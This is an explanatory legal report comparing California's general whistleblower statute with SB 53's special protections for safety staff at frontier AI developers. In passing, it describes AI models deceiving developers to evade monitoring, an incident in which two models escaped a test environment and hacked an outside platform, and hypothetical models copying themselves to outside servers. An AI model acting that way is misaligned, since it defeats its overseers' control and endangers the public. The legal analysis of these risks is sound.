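# Whistleblower protection for AI lab employees: special rules for safety staff compared with general state retaliation law

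## How retaliation law works and which statutes reach AI labs

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger in the organisation they work for, whether to a manager, a public authority or the press. Retaliation means firing or otherwise punishing that worker for a report that the law protects. The United States has no general whistleblower code. Congress and the states have passed separate statutes over several decades, often one industry or one scandal at a time, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition. Since 1 January 2026, California has had retaliation rules that bind only the developers of very large AI models. An older California statute, which still applies, binds every employer in the state. An engineer who loses a job after warning about a dangerous model may have a claim under both laws, one of them, or neither.

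### Employment at will

Employment in the United States is at will by default. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may fire a worker at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none, and the worker may quit just as freely. California states this rule in section 2922 of its Labor Code. Only Montana has a general statute requiring good cause, which applies only after a probationary period. Union agreements often require good cause too, but few AI engineers work under one.

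So a researcher who is fired days after warning that a model is dangerous has no legal claim by default, even if the dismissal was unfair. The researcher needs an exception created by a court or legislature.

California's courts created their public-policy exception to at-will employment in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). An oil company employee said that the company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme, and the state's Supreme Court let him sue. Later decisions limited the exception to policies already set out in a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), for instance, an inspector who had objected to the shipping of defective aircraft parts could sue because federal aviation rules covered the safety of those parts. Without those rules, his claim would have been much harder to bring. This is an awkward precedent for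 AI staff, who often worry about serious risks to the public that break no existing law.

Federal statutes fill little of the gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI engineer may therefore have a federal claim if they report securities fraud, but usually not if they report that a model could help someone build a weapon.

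### What a retaliation statute has to settle

Retaliation statutes differ on six points, and a worker who is safe on five of them can still lose on the sixth.

1. Whom does the statute protect? It may cover every employee or only people with certain duties. Contractors often fall outside, because in law they are not employees.
2. What may the worker report? Many statutes cover breaches of law and nothing else, while some add dangers to the public. The statute also fixes how sure the worker must be. California's standard is "reasonable cause to believe", under which a reporter who turns out to be wrong keeps the protection.
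3. To whom may the report go? The same memo may be safe with a regulator and grounds for dismissal with a journalist.
4. What may the employer not do? Dismissal and demotion are the usual cases. Some statutes also forbid rules and contracts that stop people from reporting in the first place.
5. Who must prove what? Employers nearly always offer another explanation for a dismissal, so a good deal depends on which side has to convince the court about the real one.
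6. What follows if the worker wins? The possibilities include lost pay, the job back, a penalty, legal fees and a court order that holds the employer off while the case runs.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported in October that three workers fired by OpenAI said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Employment at will allows dismissal for either reason, so the true reason matters legally only if a statute or doctrine covers these workers and the concerns they raised.

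### The two California laws

The general law here is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to all employers in all industries. The Legislature enacted it in 1984 to cover reports to government, and since 2014 it has also covered reports inside the company. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who takes information to a public agency, the police, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section also protects employees who testify before public bodies, who refuse to take part in unlawful activity, or whom the employer only suspects of reporting. Protection holds even if reporting was part of the employee's job, which matters to safety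 researchers because companies pay them to find and report problems. However, the section does not protect an employee who reports a danger without reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law or rule.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added the dedicated provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the same code. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces SB 53, a less strict bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, back to that veto. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the act consists of transparency duties, which form Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code. Developers must publish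 safety frameworks and model reports, notify the state of serious incidents and refrain from misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a breach of the transparency duties or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is roughly someone whose job includes managing the risk of serious AI incidents, and the act defines catastrophic risk by a high threshold of deaths, injuries or damage. A report of such a danger is protected even if no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this an important extension of a body of California law that had previously covered only reports of unlawful activity.

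Section 1107.1(j) sets out how the dedicated provisions relate to section 1102.5. In FindLaw's text of the section, the first paragraph provides that the dedicated provisions do not "impair or limit" section 1102.5, and it expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. The second paragraph makes the remedies cumulative, so a covered employee whose report qualifies under both laws can rely on both in one case. Frontier developers also may not sign contracts that stop covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5, and those employees may use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already ran for the general law.

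SB 53 also widened what section 1102.5 covers at AI companies, without amending that section. SB 53's transparency duties are state law, so a breach of them is a violation of a state statute within the meaning of section 1102.5. An accountant or recruiter at a large AI company who reasonably believes that it has published a false account of its safety framework can therefore report this to the Attorney General under the general law. Any later statute that puts duties on these companies will widen the section's coverage in the same way.

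Which law protects a worker can depend on when the events happened. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in California in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim left xAI in September 2025, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch's reading of the complaint. The dedicated provisions took effect more than three months after he left. Courts seldom apply new employment statutes to earlier events, so Kim will almost certainly have to rely on the older law.

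New York and Illinois now also have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. But CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the New York act.

### Which companies are frontier developers

The dedicated provisions apply only to frontier developers, so a dismissed worker may first have to show that the employer is one. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company partway through a run already qualifies if it intends to exceed that threshold.

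A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Many of the transparency duties also apply only to them, so employees of smaller developers have fewer possible breaches to report.

The threshold applies to the developer, not to each model. Section 1107 defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, which are broadly trained, general-purpose models of any size. Once a developer has crossed the threshold with one model, a covered employee may therefore report a danger from a smaller one.

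SB 53 created no public register of the developers it covers, so outsiders have had to work out who qualifies. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That list looks incomplete even for its date. In December 2025 Anthropic had written of "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and published an SB 53 compliance framework, which the act requires only of large frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) published its own framework in May, naming the California act among the legal requirements it addresses. Сизов identifies SpaceX as xAI's parent company. The act counts affiliates' revenue, and SpaceX takes in many times $500 million a year, so xAI is very probably a large developer now.

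Google DeepMind and Meta likely belong to this group too, though the evidence is thinner. Both published or updated safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so a framework written with both American and European rules in mind does not prove that the company has crossed California's threshold.

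Estimates of computing power do not settle which labs the statute covers either. In a survey of models up to mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations with fair confidence. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but called that figure speculative, with a plausible range that spans the threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold. Developers mostly do not publish these numbers, so Epoch often has to infer them from test scores. This is a problem for a worker in court, who may not know whether the employer crossed the threshold that brings it under the statute, even though the employer does.

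The list will grow if the threshold stays the same. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and warned that rules of this type must either accommodate many qualifying models or have their thresholds raised over time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the act covers it. Section 1107 uses the definition of a frontier developer in Chapter 25.1. If the Legislature changed the threshold there, some safety staff would gain or lose coverage under the dedicated provisions without any change to the Labor Code.

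### The Right to Warn letter

The demand for special rules goes back to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). In it, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained why they thought existing law failed them. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

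The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, because the companies know a great deal about the abilities and risks of their systems that the public does not, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Yet confidentiality agreements, they said, stopped employees from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. This complaint had much to do with OpenAI's exit agreements. Retaliation law did not solve the problem, they argued, because ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

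That description was accurate for section 1102.5 but a little too sweeping for the country as a whole, since New York's general statute also covers some dangers that break no law. It is also partly out of date, because SB 53's transparency duties have since turned some of what the signatories worried about into reportable breaches. The signatories did not ask for a statute but made four demands of the companies: no agreements that bar criticism over risk, an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. SB 53 made parts of these demands binding, including the anonymous channel, though it requires only a channel within the company.

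One case illustrates the gap that the signatories described. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and reported it to a government body.

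Suppose such an engineer works in California on a frontier developer's incident-response team. Her tests suggest that an unreleased model could break out and attack outside systems on a very large scale. The company has not violated any law or transparency duty. She writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her for it. Section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she has no violation to report. She does have a claim under section 1107.1 if she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was grave enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

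## Who is protected: safety staff, other employees and contractors

The engineer who wrote to the Attorney General had a claim partly because she worked on an incident-response team, which made her a covered employee under section 1107.1. If she had sold subscriptions for the same company and sent the same letter, that section would not have protected her. Section 1102.5 would not have protected her either, because the danger she reported did not involve a violation of law.

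### Covered employees and critical safety incidents

FindLaw's text of section 1107 defines a covered employee as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
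2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

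Most of these events involve actual harm, but the list describes what a covered employee's job must be about. Someone who works to prevent the theft of model weights is responsible for the risk of an incident even if no theft ever occurs. Section 1107.1 separately sets out what a covered employee may report, and it includes dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Some critics have misread the statute as letting staff speak up only once harm has occurred. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, marked SB 53 "not protected" in a table showing whether workers could report before harm occurs. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, likewise objects that a concern should not have to end in one of the listed events before a worker may report it.

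SB 53 defines critical safety incidents twice. For the transparency duties, the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The Labor Code's definition also includes theft that leads to property damage. A theft that cost a company or its customers a great deal of money but injured nobody might therefore create no duty to notify the state, though the people whose job was to prevent it would still be covered employees.

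### Broad and narrow readings

SB 53 does not define "responsible", and the Institute for Law & AI describes a wide range of possible readings. A broad reading covers any employee with some responsibility for information security, because security staff address the risk that someone will steal the model weights. That could include a substantial share of a lab's workforce. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or even just those members who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks the language is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. In early 2026 it treated the question as open and expected that a court might have to decide it. An appellate ruling within the statute's first year would be unusual.

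The wording somewhat favours the broad reading, because an employee need only assess, manage or address the risk, even if this isn't the main part of the job. California courts also tend to read worker-protection statutes generously. But legislators replaced "an employee" with a narrower term shortly before they passed the bill. If any contact with security were enough, everyone with a company laptop would qualify and the change would have had no effect. A court will probably look for an assigned duty, such as a line in a job description or a place on the incident-response rota.

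A company's own notices may help to settle whether a particular worker is covered. Section 1107.1 requires frontier developers to give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can do this by posting a notice in the workplace, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who its covered employees are, so receiving one is good evidence that a worker is covered. A worker who does not receive one may still be covered, because the definition depends on duties.

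The narrow reading would mostly hurt people who come across a danger by accident. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster might notice a model copying itself to an outside server before anyone on the safety team does. The Institute sees an advantage in protecting only a limited class, because its members are probably the best placed to assess risks. That is a fair point about the average report, but someone who finds a danger by accident may have the only evidence of it.

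### Whom section 1102.5 covers

Section 1102.5 protects "an employee" in any role, including one who refuses to break the law or whom the employer suspects of reporting. In the text current to January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, it also protects an employee who the employer believes may report later. The section also covers employees who exercised their rights under it in an earlier job, and employees with a family member who has reported or who the employer thinks has reported.

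The statutory wording on job duties and on reports that an employee "may" make dates from 2014, and the protection for relatives dates from 2016.

None of these phrases appears in FindLaw's text of section 1107.1. The omissions matter mainly for reports of dangers that break no law, because only section 1107.1 protects those reports. Covered employees who report a breach of law can still rely on section 1102.5.

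Section 1107.1 may not protect a researcher whom a lab fires by mistake. If managers hear that somebody has told the Attorney General about a dangerous model that breaks no law, and they fire the wrong person, she has disclosed nothing, and the section forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. Her lawyers could cite *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the US Supreme Court let a police officer sue over a demotion based on a mistaken belief about his politics, holding that the employer's motive was what mattered. But that was a constitutional case, and the lab would answer that California's Legislature included a rule about mistaken suspicion in section 1102.5 and left it out of section 1107.1. A researcher whom the lab fires the day before she planned to report has the same problem.

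A researcher who refuses to help publish a false account of the company's safety framework can rely on section 1102.5, because publishing it would breach SB 53. If she refuses to switch off a safeguard that neither the law nor the company's published framework requires, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53's whistleblower section protects the refusal itself. She would be safer if she also reported the danger, provided it was grave enough for SB 53 to cover the report.

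### Safety staff whose job is to report risk

Many covered employees routinely report risks. An alignment researcher, whose job is to make models behave as their developers intend, may send managers several memos a month about things that could go wrong. Employers in other fields have argued that such reports are ordinary work and so do not count as whistleblowing. A federal appeals court accepted this argument for government employees in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), but Congress overrode the decision in 2012. California's general retaliation law protects reports whether or not they are part of the employee's job.

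Section 1107.1 lacks that phrase, so a frontier developer could again argue that reports made as part of an employee's job are not protected. That argument should fail. The section protects people because their job is to deal with risk, and it expressly covers what they tell "a person with authority over the covered employee". If routine reports to a manager did not count, the section would protect safety staff mainly when they stepped outside their duties, which would be odd when those duties define who is covered. The text also doesn't support protecting letters to the Attorney General but not internal memos, since the Attorney General and managers appear in the same list of permitted recipients.

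Most routine memos will fall outside section 1107.1 because they disclose neither a breach of the transparency duties nor a catastrophic risk. A note that a model gives slightly too much help with chemistry homework is one example. A researcher who has written thirty serious warnings may also struggle to show that the last one contributed to her dismissal.

### Contractors and the ABC test

Frontier developers often use contractors for safety work, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Institute calls their exclusion from SB 53 a particularly strong limitation, and Luskin notes that the law also leaves out other well-qualified people, including consultants and external auditors. Section 1102.5 is also written for employees, but New York's general law covers some contractors.

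The label in a contract does not settle who is an employee, however. In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), California's Supreme Court adopted what lawyers call the ABC test for certain wage claims, and the Legislature extended it to the Labor Code as a whole from 2020. Under the test, now in section 2775, a person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

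- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in practice;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Sections 1102.5 and 1107 are both in the Labor Code, and neither has its own definition of "employee", so the test should apply to both. Part B is likely to be the hardest part for labs to satisfy. Frontier developers employ their own red-teamers, routinely test models before release, and publish the results, which weakens the argument that their business is building models and that attacking them is a separate service. A freelance red-teamer who works alongside those employees, on the company's systems and to its schedule, has a good argument that the company is her employer.

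The Institute suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. The ABC test may help other contractors too, because it requires neither full-time work nor a long contract, though either would make part C harder for the company to prove. But the Labor Code exempts many dealings between genuine businesses, and some professional services. For these, courts use an older test from *S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), which centres on whether the company had the right to control how the work was done. A consultant with her own firm, several clients and her own methods would probably remain a contractor.

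People who work at a lab through a staffing agency are employees of the agency, but section 1102.5 also counts a "client employer" as an employer. Section 2810.3 defines that term, roughly, as a business that obtains workers from a labor contractor for work within its usual course of business. An agency tester who reports a breach of law may therefore have a claim against the lab. The definition excludes businesses that use only a handful of such workers, and professional staff exempt from overtime pay, so an hourly-paid tester is more likely to benefit than a highly paid agency researcher.

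Section 1107.1 has no client-employer rule, but its wording might still protect some outsiders. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against "a covered employee", and the definition of that term does not require the person to be the developer's employee. Someone employed by an independent testing firm to assess catastrophic risk fits the definition. A court would probably reject this reading, though, because the legislative history strongly supports a narrower one.

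### How the Legislature narrowed the class

Contractors were part of SB 53 until eight days before the final vote. The July version protected "an employee" without limiting the kind of job, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for a hearing on 16 July. A separate clause covered outside firms that helped a developer assess, manage or address catastrophic risk. It barred the developer from using a contract or policy to stop such a firm, or its staff, from taking concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. As the analysis describes it, the clause did not mention retaliation against these firms or their staff, so even the July bill may not have protected an evaluation firm from losing its next contract for raising concerns.

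*SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the bill's 2 September version, still described protections for "employees and contractors". The 5 September amendments removed contractors and introduced the term "covered employee". They also used the language about assessing, managing or addressing risk, which in July had described the services of outside firms, to define which of the company's own employees the law would protect.

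The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed over the same summer. In July it covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The change probably made little difference to who is covered, since the same engineers guard against both harmful and harmless thefts.

The bill then moved quickly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows a 12–1 committee vote on 11 September, a 59–7 Assembly vote the next day, and the Senate's 29–8 agreement on 13 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

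Its analysis attributes the changes as a whole to "opposition concerns" and says that the whistleblower provisions therefore do not protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors. According to a CalMatters transcript, Senator Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, before amending the bill on the floor. He gave little further explanation in public. When the San Francisco Public Press asked about the late amendments, Wiener could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

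Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defence. He told the Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly against companies would go "really high". He also said that his group took seriously the labs' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private".

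Critics replied that the bill had lost much of its value. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, argued that covering the broadest possible class of workers best protects both them and the public affected by the technology. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had supported an early draft partly for its broad whistleblower provisions and was disappointed that they were narrowed to certain people in certain parts of a company. The Public Press also noted that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, advisers and board members, and that the governor's own expert panel had favoured wide coverage.

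Gandhi's concern about numbers has some merit, because protecting more people would lead to more reports, including mistaken ones, and the Institute doubts that the Attorney General's office yet has the expertise to assess them. His concern about publicity fits the text less well. Section 1107.1 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company but not to the press, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. As for trade secrets, a contract red-teamer knows the same secrets whether or not the law protects her when she warns the state. Above all, neither a fear of too many reports nor a preference for well-informed ones explains the removal of red-teamers and auditors in particular, since they are a small group and companies hire them to find dangers.

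### Eight workers

This section considers eight people connected with a large frontier developer in California, in two cases. In the first, the company has published a false account of its safety framework, which breaches SB 53. In the second, an unreleased model poses a catastrophic risk but no law has been broken. Each person has reasonable cause for concern, and all but one write to the Attorney General and face retaliation for it. The exception is a researcher's spouse, whom the company fires because the researcher wrote the letter.

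| Person | Breach of SB 53 | Lawful danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under section 1107.1 |
| Security engineer | Yes, at least under section 1102.5 | Probably, if she guards model weights |
| Post-training engineer | Yes, at least under section 1102.5 | Depends on her duties |
| Policy employee | Yes, at least under section 1102.5 | Probably not |
| Contract red-teamer | If the law treats her as an employee | If the law treats her as an employee |
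| Outside evaluator | Against her own employer only | Almost certainly not |
| Former employee | Unclear against the old company | Doubtful |
| Researcher's spouse | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Not directly |

An alignment researcher most clearly qualifies as a covered employee if her work concerns deception, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. One who studies only whether a chatbot is polite would have a weaker claim. A security engineer's coverage depends largely on what she secures. Protecting model weights relates closely to the first kind of critical safety incident, but running the company's payroll system does not.

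In post-training, engineers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training run. An engineer who trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is managing a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense of the phrase, while one who trains the same model to write better spreadsheets probably is not. Engineers move between such tasks, and section 1107 does not specify whether the relevant duties are those an engineer had when she discovered the problem, when she reported it, or when she was dismissed.

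A policy employee may write the documents that the transparency duties require and still not be a covered employee, because the definition refers to the risk of incidents, not to compliance with SB 53. The Institute notes this mismatch. She can use section 1102.5 if the documents are false, but if they are accurate and the model is still dangerous, she needs to show that her job included helping to manage the danger, such as by advising on whether to release the model.

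Luskin suggests that employees outside the covered class could instead rely on the public-policy exception from *Tameny*. This is probably too optimistic when the danger they report breaks no law. The exception requires an existing legal policy, and the obvious candidate is section 1107.1, but a company would point out that the Legislature confined that policy to covered employees.

Whether the red-teamer is protected depends on the ABC test, or on section 1102.5's client-employer rule if an agency supplied her. If she is an employee, she should have little trouble showing that she is a covered employee, because her job is to assess risk. The outside evaluator is usually an employee of the testing firm. Section 1102.5 protects her if that firm punishes her for reporting the lab, because the reported violation doesn't have to be her own employer's. It gives her no claim if the lab cancels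 the firm's contract, and the firm has no whistleblower claim because it is not an employee.

A former employee's protection depends largely on when he spoke up and who is punishing him. If he reported a breach while still at the lab, section 1102.5 forbids a later employer to retaliate against him for it. If he reported only after leaving, his old company can no longer dismiss him, but it may be able to threaten his shares or his reputation. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal discrimination statute to include former ones in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), and a California court could read section 1102.5 the same way. Section 1107 describes an employee who *is* responsible for managing risk, so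 it is less likely to cover someone who has left.

Whether the researcher's spouse is protected can depend on what she reported. The Institute criticises SB 53 for omitting family members, which it says matters especially in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects the spouse only if the researcher's act was "protected by this section", which means she reported a breach of law. A warning about a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. After such a warning, the researcher might still sue under section 1107.1 and argue that the company fired her husband to punish her. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011), where a company fired a man after his fiancée had filed a discrimination complaint, but it was interpreting a federal statute with different wording.

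## What may be reported: breaches of law and lawful dangers

Section 1102.5 protects a worker, or the worker's spouse, only if the report described a breach of law. It does not cover reports of lawful dangers, meaning serious risks to the public that break no existing law. SB 53 helps safety staff by making some irresponsible conduct unlawful and by protecting reports of a few dangers that remain lawful.

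### Violation of law as the test

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) protects employees who report breaches of local, state or federal law, but not those who report only breaches of a company's own policies or public promises. An engineer who reported in 2024 that her lab had skipped a promised safety test was protected only if she could reasonably believe that skipping it also broke a law.

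The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025), the state's official jury instruction for these cases, excludes reports of policies that an employee thinks "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like". The rule comes from *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), where the court added that a report is still protected if the employee reasonably believes the policy is unlawful as well as unwise. A safety memo may well make both complaints, for example that a release is reckless and that the published account of its tests is false. Only the complaint about the false account can bring the memo within section 1102.5.

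The employee does not have to name the law when she reports. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court held that she need only disclose information that she reasonably believes shows unlawful activity. Her motive does not matter, so she would keep the protection even if she held a grudge against her manager. She is also protected if the manager already knew about the problem, as the state's Supreme Court decided in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023). This rule helps safety researchers, who often write to managers about problems that everyone on the team has discussed. It probably applies to section 1107.1 as well, because the Legislature used the same verb, "disclosing", two years after that decision.

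An employee needs to identify a relevant law by the time she sues. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, will probably have to connect his safety warnings to some statute or rule.

### Mistaken beliefs

An employee in California can win a whistleblower claim even if he was wrong about the law, provided his mistake was reasonable. A state appeals court reached that result in December 2025 in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, a case described in Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026). Manuel Contreras complained to his supervisors that he earned less than co-workers who did similar work, relying on the state's Equal Pay Act. The act forbids unequal pay only when it is based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not believe that any of these explained the difference. The company fired him. A jury found for him, the trial judge threw out the whistleblower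 part of the verdict, and the appeals court restored it. The jury was entitled to find his mistake reasonable because a deputy labor commissioner had told him that the company might have broken the law, and because a layperson could easily misread the state's published guidance.

The test is objective, however. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, a law firm's note on the case, quotes the court as excluding employees who "unreasonably believe" they are disclosing a violation. It also reports that nobody can rely on a law that does not exist. This second limit is the bigger obstacle for AI staff. Even if a researcher is sure that releasing a model that can help design a pathogen is illegal, section 1102.5 will not protect her report unless she can point to a law that might plausibly forbid it.

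*Contreras* may also help employees when it is unclear whether SB 53 covers their lab. Suppose an employee reports a breach of the transparency duties, and her lab later proves that its largest model fell just short of 10^26 operations. SB 53 did not bind the lab, so there was no breach. Section 1102.5 should still protect her if her belief was reasonable, because she, like Contreras, relied on a real statute that turned out not to apply. Section 1107.1 would not protect her even then, because it binds only employers that actually are frontier developers.

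### Violations that have not happened yet

A safety warning is most useful before anything has gone wrong, but section 1102.5 refers to information that "discloses a violation". Judge Sanchez (2022) considered this problem in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC*, writing for the federal appeals court that covers California. Aaron Killgore's employer was preparing an environmental assessment of Army helicopter training in Texas. The Army Reserve's project leader told the team to leave out more than a decade of earlier flights at the site. Killgore told her that this violated federal environmental law, and by his account he told his supervisor too. The company fired him in June 2017, three months before the team finished the assessment.

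The company argued that no violation could occur until someone signed the assessment. The court rejected this argument because it would let an employer escape liability by firing the whistleblower before completing the illegal act. Sanchez also relied on the words in section 1102.5 that protect an employee who "may disclose" information. Those words cover a future report, not a future violation, so the point about escaping liability is the better argument. The decision is a federal court's reading of state law, so it does not bind California's own courts.

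The Killgore decision is also limited by its facts. The Army had already given the order, and the team was writing the document. An employee who learns that her lab has drafted a false safety report for publication next month is in much the same position as Killgore. An employee who fears that a model may one day hurt people is in a different position, because nobody has started to break a law.

The court took the views of Killgore's colleagues, one of whom had called the omission "unethical and probably illegal", as a sign that a jury might find his belief reasonable. His complaint that three months was too short for the work did not count by itself, but the court considered it as part of his larger complaint that the team was producing an unlawful report. AI lab staff who complain about rushed testing would be safer if they also identified the unlawful act the rush will lead to, such as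 the company publishing a summary of an assessment it never finished.

Employees who refuse to take part in an activity must meet a stricter test than those who report it. Under *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), which the Judicial Council of California cites, they must show that the activity would actually have broken the law, and the judge decides that question. Suppose a researcher reasonably but wrongly thinks a model report is misleading. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports her concern to her manager, but not if she only refuses to sign off on the report.

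### Safety promises as legal duties

Before 2026, safety frameworks were largely voluntary in California, so an employee who reported that a lab had ignored its own framework would often have had no violation of law to cite. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it imposes further duties on them and on smaller frontier developers. Any employee can now report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5. The table gives examples.

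| Duty | Who owes it | A breach that any employee could report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The lab releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise risk assessments | A large developer leaves out an assessment of catastrophic risk |
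| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers | The lab loses control of a frontier model, someone is hurt, and the lab does not tell the state |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | The lab finishes an assessment and never sends the summary |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | The lab publicly denies a danger that its own tests found |

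Reports of incidents and summaries of internal risk go to the California Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only large developers can be fined under SB 53 for breaching these duties. But a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public still violates the statute, which is enough for section 1102.5 to apply.

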